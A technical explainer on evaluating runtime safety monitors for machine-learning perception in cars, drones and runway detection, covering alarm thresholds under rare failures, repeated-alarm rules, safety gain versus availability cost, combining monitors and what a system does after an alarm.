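Turning a monitor's score into an alarm requires someone to choose a threshold. Failures are usually much rarer in use than in the tests that produce an AUROC. Suppose a camera delivers a million frames and the vision system fails on 1,000 of them. A monitor flags 95% of the failures and 5% of the good frames. If its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.99. It raises 950 true alarms and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. At 30 frames a second, that is about 1.5 false alarms every second for a little over nine hours.

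If π is the share of frames that fail, *r* the share of failures flagged and *f* the share of good frames flagged, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

When failures are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false-alarm rate *f* than on the detection rate *r*. Catching all 1,000 failures instead of 950 would raise that share only from 1.9% to 2.0%.

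A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more failures. With the same bell curves, a threshold that flags only 0.05% of the good frames catches half of the failures. That gives about 500 true alarms and 500 false ones, or roughly one false alarm a minute. The AUROC is 0.99 whichever threshold is used, because it averages the share of failures caught over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, although only rates well below 1% are useful here.

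### Choosing a threshold before knowing what will go wrong

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested 24 monitors of image classifiers against nine threats each, including new classes, blur and deliberately manipulated images. Thresholds worked best when tuned on familiar images plus examples of the threat used in the test, but developers often won't have those examples. Adding a mixture of the other eight threats instead did no better than using familiar images alone on one overall measure, and did worse on another.

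Tuning thresholds by the wrong measure can also produce a bad monitor. Dang and colleagues first chose thresholds by F1, and in 116 of 864 runs the resulting monitor rejected every test image. If 90% of the tuning images are errors, rejecting everything gives a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1, and therefore a high F1 of 0.95.

They also tried the g-mean, the square root of the product of the share of errors rejected and the share of correct outputs accepted. It falls to zero if the monitor rejects everything, but it doesn't depend on how rare failures are. In the million-frame example, the g-mean is 0.95 at the first threshold and 0.71 at the stricter one, so the threshold with more than 50 false alarms for every real one scores higher. A developer therefore also needs to estimate the failure rate in use and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

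### Waiting for several alarms in a row

A single bad frame often does no harm. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, describe a car with a tracker, which is software that remembers objects from one frame to the next. The tracker loses a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, suggest that a monitor could wait for several high-risk images before warning. They also point out that people may ignore or switch off a monitor that raises too many false warnings.

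The benefit depends on how similar successive frames are. The table is for the monitor that flags 5% of good frames, with an unbroken run of flags counted as one alarm. In the last column, a false flag has a 90% chance of recurring in the next frame, as it might if a shadow or reflection caused it.

| Flags required in a row | Delay | One false alarm every (independent frames) | One false alarm every (similar frames) |
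|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.7 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 3 | 0.07 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 5 | 0.13 seconds | 31 hours | 10 seconds |
| 45 | 1.5 seconds | practically never | 11 minutes |

Waiting for five flags would prevent almost all false alarms if frames were independent, but it hardly helps when frames are similar, because whatever caused the first false flag is still in view. The wait has to last until the cause is gone, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 20 metres in 1.5 seconds. The monitor also misses any failure shorter than the wait. Even with independent frames, a failure that lasts exactly three frames would trigger all three flags only 86% of the time.

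Correlation matters just as much for the detector's own errors. Salvi and colleagues put the rate of missed detections at about 0.23 per frame. The chance of 14 misses in a row would be roughly one in a billion if misses were independent, but 23% if a car missed once stayed missed. Their safety calculation takes the second, more cautious case and treats every missed stopped car as a crash.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

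Counting flagged frames leaves out what the alarms do to the machine. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures:

- **Safety gain** is the hazard that the monitor removes.
- **Residual hazard** is the hazard that remains despite the monitor.
- **Availability cost** is the useful operation that the monitor prevents.

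In the simplest version, safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost are each a share of all images. Suppose a detector misreads 200 of 1,000 images, and the monitor rejects 150 images, of which the detector misread 90 and read 60 correctly. The safety gain is 0.09, the residual hazard 0.11 and the availability cost 0.06. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the detector's error rate, here 0.20. Dividing the safety gain by the error rate gives the share of errors caught, here 45%.

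This version assumes that all errors are equally dangerous and all rejections equally harmful. The general version compares how the whole system performs with and without the monitor, which can give a very different result. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations, with various image faults, of a car meeting a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. Their monitor stopped the car if contrast fell too low or bounding boxes appeared implausibly between frames.

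| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors when measured frame by frame, and it rarely interfered. Over whole drives, however, it prevented only about four of eight accidents and reduced driving time by 80%, because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which makes the monitor look safer than it would be in a real car. A real car could set off again after a false alarm, so it would lose less driving time.

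Rejecting a good output can even be dangerous. In another test, a drone that had lost its position had to choose a landing zone from a camera image, and the monitor re-examined each candidate at higher resolution. The monitor appeared to remove about 80% of the hazard when it was scored on individual candidates, but it removed only about a third when it was scored on where the drone finally landed. When the monitor rejected a safe zone, the drone sometimes had no other and had to come down by parachute wherever it was.

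### Unfamiliar inputs as a stand-in for errors

Many published monitors look for unfamiliar images instead of errors. Guérin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target, mainly because the simulated perfect detector of unfamiliar images still let errors through. They add that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary, citing work showing that even ordinary test images lie outside the region spanned by the training images, so strictly speaking only the training images are certain to be familiar.

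Rejecting an unfamiliar image that the network gets right makes the system less available, while accepting a familiar image that it gets wrong leaves a hazard. Grading monitors on how well they detect unfamiliar images can also lead a developer to choose the wrong one. One of the six methods in the study records the range of the network's internal features on training images and rejects any image whose features fall outside that range. It was clearly the most cautious of the six when graded on errors, but not when graded on unfamiliarity.

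A monitor's definition of "normal" usually comes from all the training images, including those the network gets wrong. Leaving those out raised the average share of errors caught by a simple version of the range method from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at 0.68.

Li and colleagues, who showed dogs to a classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, go further and argue that the usual methods are not even good at detecting unfamiliar images. For 14 ImageNet networks, they set thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. At those thresholds, scores based on the raw outputs also accepted over 60% of the unfamiliar images on average. One reason is that a familiar photograph can contain several objects, which makes the network's output uncertain. That uncertainty makes unfamiliar images harder to detect but could help to detect errors, since such photographs are probably easy to mislabel.

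In Li and colleagues' tests, training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar images lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on altered images that still had a right answer.

The main argument for unfamiliarity monitors is precaution. Dario and colleagues accept that such a monitor will reject images the detector can read, but consider this tolerable for corrupted images because they are rare. That is reasonable as long as the monitor does not reject ordinary images. Ferreira and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the original critique, still want developers to test monitors on every likely threat, because a monitor may find errors better under some threats than others. So the two sides can agree on a test that includes unfamiliar images but counts only the vision system's errors as failures.

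### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues ran such a test with three monitors in series:

1. The conditions monitor uses other sensors to check whether the aircraft is inside the approach cone: between about 150 metres and 5.6 kilometres from the runway, within set limits on its path and tilt.
2. The input monitor is the one described earlier, which looks for unusual values of four simple image statistics.
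3. The model monitor records the ranges of the detector's raw outputs for correct detections in training, and flags a new detection whose outputs fall outside them.

The researchers trained the detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways, all from inside the cone, and tested it on 79 other runways. The table gives results per 1,000 test images, and its last column is calculated from the published figures.

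| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Input | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Model | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| Conditions and input | 74 | 127 | 275 | 19.5% |
| Conditions and model | 74 | 127 | 203 | 17.6% |
| Input and model | 71 | 131 | 202 | 18.0% |
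| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 39% of the images that the detector had read correctly. The error rate among the images they accepted was only slightly lower than among all the images. The monitors caught 97 errors, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 82. Only the model monitor clearly beat chance on its own. It rejected 106 images, of which the detector had misread 40, compared with about 21 in a random selection of the same size.

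Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, since two monitors that reject images at random would also catch mostly different errors. A stronger reason to use the conditions monitor is that the developers never trained the detector to work outside the cone.

The researchers then corrupted the images. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the conditions monitor could not react, and the researchers tested only the other two monitors. These figures are again per 1,000 images.

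| Corruption | Detector errors | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: good images rejected | Model monitor: errors caught | Model monitor: good images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium fog | 261 | 199 | 587 | 57 | 86 |
| Medium frosted blur | 386 | 60 | 134 | 62 | 108 |
| Medium defocus blur | 421 | 421 | 579 | 94 | 116 |
| Strong noise | 816 | 816 | 184 | 47 | 85 |

The input monitor rejected every image with medium defocus blur or strong noise, which prevented all errors but left no usable output under those conditions. The model monitor did worse than chance on strong noise. Only 36% of the images it rejected were errors, although the detector misread 82% of the images overall. This is possibly because the monitor checks the raw outputs behind reported boxes, and a detector that misses the runway may report no boxes.

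Dario and colleagues recommend putting the input monitor first, so that the model monitor checks only images that look normal. They also conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

### When a second monitor adds information

A second monitor adds information if it can separate right outputs from wrong ones among those the first scores the same. On the uncorrupted runway images, adding the input monitor to the other two led to 131 more rejections per 1,000 images, of which 23 were errors. That is 17.6%, the same as the error rate among all the images the other two had accepted, so the input monitor did no better than rejecting accepted images at random. It would help in a mix of ordinary and very noisy images, because the detector misreads the noisy ones four times as often.

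How to combine two monitors depends on which mistake is worse. Take two copies of the monitor from the million-frame example, each flagging 95% of failures and 5% of good frames:

| Rule | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Either flags, mistakes independent | 998 | 97,400 | 1.0% |
| Both flag, mistakes independent | 902 | 2,500 | 27% |
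| Both flag, second repeats 80% of the first's false flags | 902 | 40,000 | 2.2% |

Requiring both monitors to raise a flag cuts false alarms twentyfold if their mistakes are unrelated, but by only a fifth if they make mostly the same mistakes. Two scores computed from the same raw outputs are likely to make the same mistakes. For this reason, CANARY, which adds feature distances to softmax confidence, first removes the part that overlaps.

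Monitors that work on different principles behave differently. *Monitizer* (2024) compared monitors of a network that reads handwritten digits and found barely any common pattern in which monitors did best on noise, rotation, higher contrast, inverted colours and unfamiliar characters. But combining monitors with different strengths doesn't always improve detection. Li and colleagues added a feature distance to the top softmax score, and the sum detected unfamiliar textures better than either score alone for some networks, but had no clear advantage on two other image collections.

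A separate sensor is probably a better choice because its mistakes have different causes. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that compare a segmented image with laser distance measurements, or one camera's detections with a second camera's to find missed objects. They consider such checks very powerful for shapes and positions, but simple sensor signals can't confirm what an object is. Two cameras may also both miss a pedestrian in fog.

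### Monitors that learn which conditions are dangerous

Salvi and colleagues built a monitor from rules that people can read. It sorts driving conditions into groups and learns whether the detector tends to miss objects in each. The logic is "fuzzy", which means that an image belongs to a group to a degree:

$$\text{membership} = \frac{1}{1 + d^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here *d* is the distance between the image's conditions and the group's typical example, and σ is the spread of the group. An image at a distance of σ has a membership of 0.5. The conditions include weather, road type, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur.

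The method learned ten groups from 6,127 BDD100K images, and two of the groups were unreliable. The typical example was a very dark, low-contrast city street on a clear night for one and an overcast city street by day for the other. Engineers can turn such groups into a written list of conditions in which the car may use the detector, and can check the list by looking at the example images.

The monitor did much worse as a runtime alarm. Salvi and colleagues took 2,626 other images, excluded the two unreliable groups, and tested the monitor on the rest.

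| Monitor | Safety gain, any missed object | Availability cost | Safety gain, missed car ahead | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.431 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.032 |

The fuzzy monitor seldom interfered, but it caught only about 4% of the images with a missed object and none of those with a missed car directly ahead. The paper nevertheless describes it as improving safety more than the other monitors while maintaining availability. Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to having already excluded the dangerous conditions. That may explain the result for cars ahead, since there were only about 11 such misses, but it doesn't explain the 4% figure, because the detector still missed something in about 40% of the images.

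Small differences between the rows mean little. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, but in the published table the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47.

Vardal and colleagues, at the universities of York and Oxford, trained a neural network as the monitor. They took 4,110 small pictures of speed-limit signs and added haze and blur at five levels each, which gave 25 versions of the whole set. They then measured how accurately an existing sign classifier read each version and assigned a driving mode to all the images in it:

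| Classifier's accuracy on the version | Versions | Driving mode |
|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 15 | normal |
| 40% to 70% | 7 | limited top speed |
| Below 40% | 3 | stop or hand over to a person |

The monitor learned to predict the mode from a single image and was right 92% of the time, compared with 60% for always answering "normal". Every image in a version has the same label whether or not the classifier read it correctly, so the 92% does not measure the share of misread signs that the monitor catches. In normal mode, the classifier could still misread up to 30% of signs.

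The test was also easy. It used the same 25 combinations of haze and blur as the training, and the random split probably put differently damaged copies of the same photograph in both the training and test sets. Vardal and colleagues present the work as a first demonstration and plan to use more realistic damage. The method is attractive because it ties each alarm to a response the vehicle can carry out.

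### What to do after an alarm

According to Ferreira and colleagues, most research on monitors doesn't address what the machine should do after an alarm. The right response depends on what else the machine can rely on.

| Response | When it helps | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the output | another frame or a person can supply the answer | the discarded detection was real |
| Lower the detection threshold | the detector still produces weak candidates | more false detections |
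| Slow down | the machine needs more time or more images | traffic behind, lost time |
| Switch sensor | the other sensor does not share the fault | it may lack the information needed |
| Hand over to a person | the person is alert and has several seconds | too little time to react |

Discarding an output works in a laboratory, where a doctor can look at the slide instead. It makes little sense for a car whose detector reports an empty road, because discarding that report doesn't reveal whether anyone is there. The German Aerospace Center's approach, which lowers the detection threshold on poor images, keeps the system running.

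Slowing from 100 to 60 km/h cuts the stopping distance from 97 metres to 45, assuming the same reaction time and braking as in the Tesla example. Slowing down also gives the camera more frames of each object before the car reaches it. Stopping altogether is riskier, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway.

Safety engineers often prefer to switch to a simpler control program that doesn't use the suspect component. This is difficult when the component is the machine's only source of visual information, because few simple programs can drive a car without it. A backup sensor can replace a faulty camera, and software can sometimes repair the image by removing haze, noise or water drops if the monitor has identified the cause. Neither helps when the problem is a kind of object that the network wasn't trained to recognize. The network can sometimes give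 a vaguer but safer answer instead, such as "vehicle" when it can't distinguish a car from a truck.

Handing control to a person is the usual last resort, but Ferreira and colleagues call it hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction. The investigation of Tesla's visibility warning concerns alerts that came too late or not at all. False alarms are also a problem, because drivers learn to ignore the warnings.

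A system can use different alarm thresholds for different responses. A loose one may be acceptable for lowering the detection threshold, which the system can do fairly often without much harm. A handover needs a much stricter threshold than even the strict one in the million-frame example, which gives about one false alarm a minute.

Ferreira and colleagues recommend testing the whole system to find out whether an alarm and its response work together. Engineers can replay the same scenarios with and without the monitor, and count the dangerous situations it prevented and the times it intervened unnecessarily.
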